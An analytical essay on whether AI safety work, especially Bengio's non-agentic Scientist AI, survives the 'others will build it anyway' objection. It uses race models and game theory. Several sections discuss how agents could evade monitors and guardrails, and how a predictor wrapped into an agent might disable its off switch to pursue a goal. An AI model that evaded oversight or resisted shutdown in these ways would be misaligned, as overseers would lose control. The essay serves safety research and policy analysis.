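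Even judged by consequences, an AI company is in a weaker position than George. Williams stipulates that the other chemist will certainly take the job and do it more zealously, whereas a company can only guess what its rivals would do. The benefit of hiring George is that he would work slowly, so the older man's argument would fail if George were the best weapons chemist in the laboratory. A company that says it is developing AI reluctantly while leading the field has the same difficulty.

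Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) examines the excuse from a position more sympathetic to utilitarianism. He is wary of people who refuse to take part just to keep their hands clean. But he thinks people who use the excuse often overlook side effects, such as the influence of one person's refusal on others, and that the excuse also fails when many people each do a little harm.

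His best-known example has a hundred villagers, each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty about this, so the next week each of them takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers lose just as much food. If tiny harms counted for nothing, the bandits could steal every lunch without any of them doing wrong.

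A researcher among a thousand at an AI company is in a similar position. One resignation would not noticeably delay the next model, but the thousand researchers together make that model possible. The company can replace one excellent researcher fairly easily, but it would struggle if a hundred left in the same month, because few people in the world can do the work. Bengio addressed his letter to all the researchers at once, so "they would just replace me" is a weaker answer to it than to a private request.

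The excuse also holds only if somebody else would certainly do the same thing, equally well and at the same time. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would cause the same harm, refusing still prevents a tenth of it on average. If the replacement takes six months to catch up, refusing delays the harm by six months, which is three times as long as the public waited for a model like Mythos. Preventing a tenth of an ordinary harm might not be worth giving up a career, but preventing a tenth of a harm that could kill millions of people is a strong reason to refuse. Anyone who goes ahead in that case needs a better justification than the existence of a willing competitor.

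## Where non-agentic design is more exposed than other safety work

The best reason to think that "others will build it anyway" counts more heavily against Bengio's proposal than against other safety work is that a company that replaced its agents with Scientist AI would no longer have an agent to sell. A company can test its agent more carefully and still sell it. Critics can add that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent, that it can't defend against a rogue system by itself, and that it may be ready too late.

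### What buyers lose without an agent

Introducing his April 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin said that Scientist AI faces a commercial problem because the world wants agents and it isn't one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that building agents makes business sense for companies because users want them.

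The idea of selling a tool instead is older than LawZero. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver. An agent would also carry out the action it calculated to be best. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that such tools will lose to agents because agents are worth more to buyers and because acting makes an AI more intelligent.

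The economic half of the argument is that people pay for results. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. Leaving the last step to a person also slows the whole process. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, a better algorithm can at most double the trading speed.

If people account for a share $s$ of the time a job takes, removing them makes the job $1/(1-s)$ times as fast. Suppose an AI works on a problem for nine hours and a person then spends an hour checking the answer and acting on it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a later AI does its part in six minutes, the person accounts for 91% of the time, and removing them makes the job eleven times as fast. A better Scientist AI would therefore give its users a stronger reason to automate the last step.

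People working with an AI may also stop adding anything to its choices. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

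How much a buyer loses by choosing a non-agentic system depends on the job. If a predictor suggests a new drug, doctors still have to run trials that last years, so a week of human deliberation adds little delay. In trading, customer service or programming, the same deliberation could remove most of the benefit. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that banks and armed forces might pay for a safer system even if it were less capable, because an agent's mistakes could be disastrous. Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such customers. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

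An aligned agent doesn't have this problem, so the adoption and displacement claims are stronger against Scientist AI when its developer offers it in place of agents.

### Whether acting also makes an AI smarter

Gwern's other argument would be more damaging to Bengio, because it implies that a tool is worse than an agent even at answering questions. A system that has learned to choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. Similarly, medical researchers who analyse a trial as the results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need.

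Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool, since it can always answer without acting, and can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The proof covers ability but not trust. An agent could in principle give only honest answers, but Bengio objects that training it to get results may give it reasons to answer dishonestly. A user who needs a reliable estimate of danger might then prefer a slightly less able predictor. This is a good reply on safety, but it doesn't help much with rivals who compete on ability and don't share Bengio's concern.

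Bengio also thinks a predictor can get much of the benefit of experiments without being an agent. He separates working out which experiment would be most informative from carrying it out. If $T$ stands for the competing theories and $O$ for the outcome of experiment $e$, the expected information gain is

$$I(e) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_{O}\,[\,H(T \mid O, e)\,],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. A good experiment is one whose result, on average, leaves much less doubt about which theory is right.

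The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how to train a system to find such experiments. The system proposes an experiment, picks a theory at random, weighted by its probability, and simulates the outcome if that theory were true. Repeating this many times produces artificial data for training a second network to estimate information gain with little compute. Developers use that network to train a generator of promising experiments. A guardrail screens the experiments for harm before people carry them out.

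Developers can add the results to a larger dataset for the next training run, but consequence-invariance forbids using them to reward the current Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio acknowledges that a Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new observations, and he hopes to use what other researchers discover about continual learning. Meanwhile, a rival's agent could act, observe the result and adjust thousands of times a day.

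Practical skills may suffer most. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, AI models had an enormous amount of knowledge but were bad at navigating web pages until developers did a lot of extra training. Bengio replied that a Scientist AI could learn from recordings of what any agent did and what followed. That seems plausible for web pages, where recordings are easy to make, but it is less clear for tasks nobody has done before.

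Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable, if anything, because it would have to break its reasoning into statements that it can check against each other, and because it would look for causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical because companies would surely invest more in the method if it made their models better. Bengio answered that they were preoccupied with small improvements to their existing methods and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He published it in July 2026, so companies can now judge it, but the paper reports no experiments showing a gain in capability.

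### Turning the predictor into an agent

Suppose that Scientist AI worked and that many people had it. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that somebody could turn it into an unguarded agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal and then feeding back what happened after each action. A short program could do this. At each step $t$ it would list the available actions and choose

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; Q(G \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)),$$

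where $G$ is the statement that the goal gets achieved, $h_t$ is the record of events so far, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the system takes action $a$. The program would carry out $a_t$, add the result to the record and ask again.

The Predictor could be perfectly honest and the resulting agent could still be dangerous. If the goal is to keep a website online for a year, the Predictor might correctly estimate that disabling the off switch would improve the odds. A program that always picks the most promising action would then disable it. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, writing that risks from instrumental goals could return "even without a formal reward function". (An instrumental goal is one that is useful for reaching almost any other, such as staying switched on.)

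A rival who obtained an aligned agent could misuse it too. The rival could order it to do harm if it followed its owner's orders, or try to train away its refusals if its developer had trained it to refuse. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes the general point that anyone who can build an aligned AGI can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one, so the danger is hardly an argument against one line of research in particular.

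Refusal training would put at least some obstacle in the way of someone who stole an aligned agent, whereas the Predictor's guardrail is ordinary code that a thief could leave out. But an aligned agent can already operate computers and carry out long tasks, while a predictor converted into an agent might be clumsy at first. Either theft would help a group that had no good agents, but wouldn't add much to the power of a company that already had them.

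Conversion is a more serious problem for a world that has agreed to use predictors instead of agents. Inspectors might be able to monitor the huge data centres where companies train new models, but they would find it much harder to check what small programs people were running around predictors they already had. Each country or company would know that its rivals could build an agent quickly, so it would have a reason to prepare one of its own.

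Some readers of the 2025 paper doubted that there is a sharp line between agents and predictors. Under the online post in which Bengio and colleagues presented the paper, one commenter argued that an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. Another commenter defended the proposal, arguing that rewarding an AI for results over years of interaction with the world almost guarantees a powerful agent, while training it only on its answers makes one much less likely. People might still turn such a system into an agent, but they could choose not to.

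The defence is convincing for a careful developer, because a system that doesn't pursue goals unless somebody adds them is valuable. But the defence offers no protection from rivals, who can choose differently and would often make money by doing so.

Bengio and colleagues concede that people may need a safe agent to defend them against a rogue one. Conversion also strengthens this claim, because a hostile group could turn a predictor into a rogue agent. This is a strong objection to relying on predictors alone, but it matters less while companies have plenty of agents, since defenders could use those and have a Scientist AI check the agents' actions.

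### Guardrails that companies might accept

Bengio's first answer to the demand for agents is to let companies keep them. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero is prioritizing the guardrail because companies could add it to their existing systems without changing how they build agents. Companies already use monitors, which the guardrail would replace or supplement.

Bengio thinks companies currently have two kinds of monitor, both unsatisfactory. A small network that recognises harmful behaviour costs little to run, but a clever agent may find harmful behaviour it misses. A full-sized language model is harder to fool, but it costs about as much to run as the agent, and its training may have made it dishonest too. Wiblin gave the example of Anthropic using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He thought even a less intelligent guardrail might help, because it would be built differently and be less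 likely to hide the agent's misbehaviour.

The estimate that a full-strength guardrail would double the computing a company needs assumes that the company has no full-sized monitor. A company that already pays for one could replace it with a Scientist AI of the same size and run that for roughly the same money, though somebody would still have to pay to train it.

The running cost could be much more or much less than double, depending on how often and how thoroughly the guardrail checks. If a simple check costs as much as the action, checking every action doubles the running cost, while checking one in ten adds 10%. If a thorough check costs ten times as much as the action, checking every action makes the running cost eleven times as large, and checking one in ten doubles it.

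Companies would therefore want a cheap filter like OpenAI's to decide which actions get a thorough check. That saves money but brings back the problem with small monitors, because if an agent fools the filter, the guardrail never checks its action.

False alarms could put customers off more than the price. Bengio wants the guardrail to be cautious when it is unsure. If it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, an agent would finish a job of 100 such actions without interruption only 37% of the time. At 0.1%, the figure would be 90%. A company losing business to a rival with a laxer monitor could raise the threshold for blocking, which is easier than removing the guardrail and harder for outsiders to notice. Other strict monitors have the same drawback, so LawZero needs to show that its guardrail raises fewer false alarms than they do at the same level of safety.

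### The cheapest version has the weakest guarantee

Companies are most likely to try a guardrail that LawZero makes by fine-tuning an existing model. But that version doesn't have the mathematical guarantee. The reason is clear from the theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which says roughly that

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error before training starts, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase any such share.

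Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how small $R$ might be. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. The example is meant only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

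Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned to imitate people, not with a random network. Its developers may also have rewarded it for getting results. If the model had learned a general tendency to hide danger, that tendency could produce all 10,000 mistakes together, and we could learn nothing from the tiny number above. Bengio accepts that fine-tuning loses the guarantee, but he thinks the result would probably be good enough.

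Training the guardrail from scratch would restore the guarantee for the Predictor, if the assumptions hold, but it wouldn't prevent a separately trained agent from exploiting the guardrail's ordinary mistakes. The agent might learn which actions the guardrail refuses and look for harmful ones it allows. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect and a determined opponent will find a way around it. He would solve this by controlling the training of both the agent and the guardrail, but if a rival built the agent, LawZero would control only the guardrail.

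This makes the guardrail less impressive than the proofs might suggest, but the weakness isn't specific to non-agentic design, since today's alignment methods also lack guarantees.

### An agent built on the same predictor

Bengio's more ambitious answer is to build a safe agent. Wiblin had this plan in mind when he said the demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection "until recently". Bengio admitted he had contributed to the misunderstanding by talking so much about predictors that don't act.

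In the agentic version, one network would both choose actions and check them for harm. It would also estimate how much to trust its answers, and developers would avoid training it towards actions whose harm it couldn't judge reliably.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April that the mathematics behind the Predictor could give this agent similar guarantees. The July paper doesn't prove that, and leaves the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.

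The paper addresses the worry that non-agentic systems would lose to rivals. The code around the Predictor can search databases, run simulations and take actions under rules that people can inspect, while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. But consequence-invariance still rules out training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions in the world.

The agentic version has to compete without a kind of training that other companies use freely. The handicap may be small if recordings of past actions are nearly as useful as live practice. Otherwise, rivals will have better agents, and the adoption claim will count against this version too. The size of the handicap is still unknown because some of Bengio's replies are much better supported than others.

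| Bengio's reply | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| A Predictor trained from scratch is very unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals | A proof that depends on assumptions still in need of support |
| Companies can add a guardrail without changing how they build agents | The fact that they already use monitors |
| A full-strength guardrail would roughly double computing needs | A rough estimate |
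| An agentic version can have similar guarantees | Bengio's expectation; the July proof doesn't cover it |
| Capability should not fall and may rise | Theoretical reasons and related research; LawZero plans experiments to test it |

None of these replies is yet based on tests of a trained Scientist AI. The planned comparison between small models could provide such evidence fairly soon for honesty and capability. It would provide less evidence about agents, since a small model that answers questions well may still be poor at long tasks.

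### Arriving late and small

Wiblin also reported a worry that the work will come too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for a convincing demonstration, but training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. Even with the money from Canada and Germany, LawZero can afford only the demonstration.

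Alignment research can also be late, but researchers at a leading company can try an idea on its newest model within a week. LawZero needs a new model to test its method fully, because the guarantee requires training from scratch. This disadvantage comes from the design's change in training rather than its lack of agency, so a radically new way of training agents would have the same problem.

LawZero plans to have something useful ready at every stage. Engineers would first release data-preparation tools and a small or fine-tuned guardrail while working on versions with stronger guarantees. The early guardrail would give them more time to finish those versions only if companies didn't respond to the extra safety by giving their agents more dangerous jobs.

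The first large customer might be a company that is behind in the current race, or a coalition of countries. Wiblin suggested that a trailing company would risk less by trying a different method, and Bengio found this plausible, though neither could name a likely candidate. Bengio was more interested in the coalition. Governments without a leading AI company have no profitable agents to give up, so they lack the usual reason to refuse. They would still need to attract engineers and buy many chips.

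### Which uses the objection singles out

Scientist AI is more exposed to the objection than alignment is if it is meant to replace agents entirely. Some hospitals, laboratories and banks might choose it voluntarily, because waiting for a person would harm them much less than a serious mistake, but most software companies and traders would not. Replacing agents throughout the economy would take laws or an international agreement, which would have to restrict the programs people build around predictors as well as the training of new models.

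Scientist AI used as a guardrail is about as exposed as any other monitor that costs the same and blocks as many harmless actions. A rival can install it and keep selling agents, so Gwern's economic argument hardly applies. The danger is that companies will choose the cheap version, set a lax threshold and then advertise the strong guarantee that applies to a different version.

As a research tool, Scientist AI needs very few users, because one laboratory could use it to find a better safety method and publish the result. Its main problem is timing. Bengio's most urgent request to companies is not to let untrusted AI design its successors, but Wiblin thought they were already on course to automate their research that way. Gwern's argument about speed will be strongest if they succeed first, because a predictor that needs people to run its experiments will then be competing with agents that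 can run their own.

The agentic version would face much the same objection as an alignment method with the same cost and capability, because a company that adopted it would still have an agent to sell. Unlike many alignment methods, though, for now it requires somebody to spend billions of dollars on a new model before rivals can see whether it is worth copying.

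## How to tell whether a safety measure changes rivals' choices

A safety measure changes rivals' choices if it would lead a rival who cares only about its own ends to choose differently. Less selfish rivals may copy a careful developer out of conscience, but the test should use a selfish rival because that is usually who people have in mind when they say that others will build it anyway.

A small game shows how the test works. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 10, and each chooses to be careful or careless. If they make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one is careless, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 2, because careless work is faster. Each careless developer causes accidents that lower each developer's payoff by 2. The table gives A's payoff first.

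| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A is careless | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

B does better by being careless whatever A does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if A is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if A is careless. A is in the same position, so both are careless and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by both being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI companies and countries face this kind of problem.

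The numbers are invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired, supports the two assumptions behind them: companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they do to others, and a company that invests heavily in safety may lose ground to a faster one. In the game, a developer gains 3 more of the prize by being careless and loses only 2 to accidents. Its carelessness also makes the other developer lose 5, which a selfish developer ignores.

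Now suppose that A discovers a perfect safety method that lets it compete as well as a careless developer would, and keeps the method secret. B then gets 3 by being careless (half the prize, minus 2 for its own accidents) and 2 by being careful. A no longer causes accidents, but B still gains 1 by being careless. This is true whether A's system is an aligned agent or a predictor without goals.

### Three changes that make carefulness pay

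In this game, B chooses to be careful when

$$g < h + f,$$

where $g$ is the extra share of the prize that carelessness brings, $h$ is the harm that B's own carelessness does to B, and $f$ is any penalty for being careless. At the start $g$ is 3, $h$ is 2 and $f$ is zero, so B is careless.

A safe method that gives up less performance lowers $g$. Suppose both developers can use a method that narrows the split between a careless developer and a careful one to 5.5 and 4.5. If A is careful, B gets 5 by being careful and 3.5 by being careless. If A is careless, B gets 2.5 by being careful and 1 by being careless. B is now careful either way. The method can still give up some performance, since any split closer than 7 to 3 would have the same effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs and measuring on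 realistic tasks how much performance they still give up.

A large enough fine makes B careful even if the method doesn't improve. With a fine of 2, B gets only 4 from being careless if A is careful and −1 if A is careless, so B is careful in both cases. Any fine above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed 2.

The developers could also make a conditional commitment, each promising to be careful as long as the other is. If B breaks its promise, A responds by becoming careless too, and B gets 1 instead of 5. B should believe this threat, because A would rather have 1 than 0. But A is just as tempted to cheat while B is careful, so each needs a way to check on the other.

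How quickly developers must detect cheating depends on how much a temporary lead is worth. Suppose the race lasts ten months and the payoffs build up evenly. A developer that keeps the promise gets 0.5 a month. One that cheats gets 0.6 a month until the other developer notices and 0.1 a month afterwards, so it gains from cheating only if it goes unnoticed for more than eight months. If a lead of a few weeks could decide who wins the whole prize, detection would have to be much faster.

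### Why a safe method would make regulation easier

Many developers doubt that their systems will do any harm. For a rival who expects none, $h$ is zero, and the cheaper method alone won't make it careful, because 5.5 is still more than 5. It will be careful only if it faces a fine, which must exceed 3 under the old 8 to 2 split but only 0.5 under the new one.

Bengio claims that a competent, demonstrably safe AI would make regulation easier. He told 80,000 Hours that governments would still need rules, because some companies would do the wrong thing even when they could do the right thing. The game supports both points, since the better method cuts the necessary fine by five-sixths, but the rival who expects no harm stays careless without a fine.

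The difference matters most when enforcement is weak. If a regulator catches one offender in five, the fine must exceed 15 under the old split, which is more than the whole prize. A company might be unable to pay it, or might expect the government to back down. Under the new split, a fine of just over 2.5 would be enough.

A safety method that puts a careful developer at less of a disadvantage also makes it easier for one country to regulate alone. Suppose a government forces its own developer to be careful while a foreign rival stays careless. The developer's share of the prize falls from 5 to 2 under the old split but only to 4.5 under the new one, so the government has much less reason to fear that its rules will hand the industry to another country.

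All this depends on the safe method being competitive. If the only safe system were a predictor and most customers wanted agents, a careful developer might keep only 1 unit of the prize. The fine would then have to exceed 4 units to deter a rival who expected no harm, which would make regulation harder. Bengio's claim is therefore much more convincing for a cheap guardrail or a safe agent than for Scientist AI as a replacement for agents.

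### When one developer's caution is enough

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game. Suppose that a single careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, which costs each of them 4, and that a second careless developer adds nothing to the damage. The payoffs become:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| A is careless | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

B now prefers to be careful if A is, because 5 is more than 4. If A is careless, the disaster will happen anyway, so B might as well be careless too. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so A's restraint passes the test as long as B can see it and expects it to last, even if nobody fines B or sells it a cheaper method.

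*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race in which two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the leader has gone. When that risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when it is high, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

Fudenberg and Koh quote what the heads of two AI companies said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 as evidence that firms may think this way. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers fit the prisoner's dilemma equally well, because both developers prefer 5 each to 1 each in that game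 too. A better question would be whether Google DeepMind would stay paused if its rivals had stopped and it could overtake them.

Fudenberg and Koh find that even firms that want to stop together may race until disaster strikes if each learns only slowly that the other has stopped. In a version of their model where stopping at once would be best for both, each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. They always race to disaster if the suspicion is strong, and may either stop immediately or race to disaster if it is moderate. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

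*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds, arguing that racing increases several risks to the racer, may bring smaller benefits than it appears to, and makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, carelessness isn't in even a selfish rival's interest, and good arguments might change its choice. But the rival has to believe the argument, and a company close to winning has strong reasons to doubt it.

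In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they also built up a risk to the participant, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers linked unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as attitudes to risk. This suggests that visible caution could lead a rival to act more safely, though AI companies, unlike the participants, answer to investors and put other people at risk as well as themselves.

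### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

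A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works. The number $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when $se/\mu = 1/n$, so each team chooses

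$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if this number is above 1. More teams or more enmity make everyone less careful. A larger $\mu$ makes everyone more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

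| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, for instance, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

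In this model, if five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and one drops out, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. Each remaining team is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster and takes more care. This is the opposite of what the displacement claim predicts. But these teams all choose the same level of safety, while people who make the displacement claim worry that the most careful team will be the one to leave.

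*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that a later model by Emery-Xu and others largely reversed the finding that information is dangerous. In that model, publishing capabilities reduced risk except when rivalry was intense and cutting corners almost guaranteed victory.

What teams know about their rivals also matters. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, which can frighten a leader into hurrying. They choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what the others choose. A team can keep a conditional commitment only if it learns, in time to respond, how careful its rivals are being.

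### Safety gains that companies spend on speed

A better safety method can change rivals' choices for the worse. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) asked whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why they might not. If researchers found a cheap way to align many systems and told every company about it, the systems on the market a few years later could be just as dangerous as before, because companies would have used the extra safety to build more powerful ones.

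This is called risk compensation. It also happens when cyclists ride less cautiously because they are wearing helmets. It usually cancels only part of the benefit, but in a competitive race it can cancel all of it.

Suppose a company's chance of causing a disaster is $k$ times its system's performance, $p$, and it earns $p$ if it avoids a disaster and nothing otherwise. Its expected earnings are $p(1 - kp)$, which are highest at $p = 1/(2k)$. At that performance, the chance of disaster is 50% whatever $k$ is. If $k$ is 0.1, the company chooses a performance of 5. If researchers halve $k$, the company doubles performance to 10 and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

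Now suppose no company can raise performance above 10 at a reasonable cost. If researchers halve $k$ again, the company would like a performance of 20 but has to stay at 10, so the risk finally falls to 25%. Trager and his co-authors' model has a similar limit. Small safety improvements may not reduce the risk until companies reach that limit, but further improvements then do. Reckless companies already at the limit therefore benefit most, while those that had been holding back for safety's sake may hold back less.

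Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement can even raise the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. It also notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research helps companies build more capable systems. This would push the limit itself outwards, and some of the benefit would disappear even for companies at the limit.

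Jensen and colleagues describe what makes a safety method hold up as systems improve. In their model, the odds that a developer avoids disaster are

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta},$$

where $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the computing power it spends on safety and on performance, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance $p$ rises. If the developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.5, they rise by 19% if $\theta$ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if $\theta$ is 1.5. A method that works only on today's models may therefore lose its value as developers grow, even if they keep spending the same fraction of their computing power on safety.

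They also find that subsidizing a developer who is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes everyone less safe. But a government can make disaster as unlikely as it likes by giving one developer a large enough subsidy, because that developer no longer has to hurry.

Newer models suggest that companies would waste only part of a safety gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the race) by at least

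$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, this is 8.3% a month. Companies bound by a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none of them could get ahead by refusing.

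Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan reports with more productive safety research, racing faster cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. The true loss could be larger, because the companies in the model can't respond by cutting their safety spending.

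Unilateral restraint also has some effect on rivals in this model. If one company slows almost to a halt, the other two cut their capability spending from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same slow pace would achieve. Gan presents all these figures as illustrations, and the starting risk comes from a scenario by a think tank, the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. But they show that rivals who race hard may still slow down a little when one company nearly stops.

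### Making the safe pace faster

Safety research can also make rivals more willing to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any moment, from zero to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed $g_s$, and there is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

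The firms' behaviour depends on the effective hazard $\lambda$, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

- if $\lambda$ is below $(1-g_s)(\alpha-\beta)$, they cannot sustain a safe pace together;
- if $\lambda$ lies between that level and $(1-g_s)\alpha$, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other;
- if $\lambda$ is above $(1-g_s)\alpha$, a safe pace is still stable, but racing regardless of what happens is not.

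With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and a constant hazard of 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety, the firms race if safety research moves at half their top speed, because the two boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. If it moves at nine-tenths of their top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing regardless is no longer stable. Faster safety research changes what selfish firms do here because it leaves them little to gain from racing over the safe pace. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily as capability pulls ahead, racing can remain stable even when safety research is nearly as fast as the firms.

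Secrecy makes restraint harder here too. A firm that can hide its latest models builds a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the risk is intermediate and never rises too high, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if hidden work becomes known soon enough.

The models reach different conclusions partly because safety research can have two different effects. It can make careful development more competitive, which lowers $g$ in the two-developer game and encourages rivals to be careful. A safe method that performs nearly as well as the reckless one has this effect. Safety research can also make careless development less dangerous, which lowers $h$ and encourages rivals to take risks. This happens, for example, when a patch lets companies run reckless systems with fewer accidents.

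### Five kinds of safety measure

The game makes it possible to sort safety measures by how they affect a selfish rival.

| Kind of measure | Example | Does a selfish rival choose differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes only one's own system safe | A secret alignment method | No, unless it will be careful when others are |
| Makes safety cheaper for everyone | A published method or an inexpensive guardrail | Yes, if carelessness no longer brings enough extra business |
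| Informs everyone | A public demonstration that a common training method produces deception | Yes, if the rival now expects enough harm to itself |
| Changes the payoffs | A fine, legal liability or a verified promise | Yes, if the penalty is large enough and likely enough |
| Protects people whoever builds | Software patches or stockpiled vaccines | No, and it may become less careful |

Information often works best alongside a safety method that puts careful developers at less of a disadvantage. Under the 5.5 to 4.5 split, a rival that expects no harm is careless, but it becomes careful once researchers convince it that its own accidents will lower its payoff by 2. Under the 8 to 2 split, the same evidence isn't enough, because carelessness still brings it 3.

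Protection can be well worth having even though it fails the test. In the original game, defences that halve the damage from accidents leave both developers careless, but each ends up with 3 instead of 1. Protection can also do harm, because fear of accidents may be all that keeps rivals careful. If carelessness brought only 1.5 more of the prize, both developers would be careful and get 5 each. Halving the damage would then make them both careless and leave them with only 3 each. A government that pays for such defences should therefore consider raising the penalty for carelessness at the same time.

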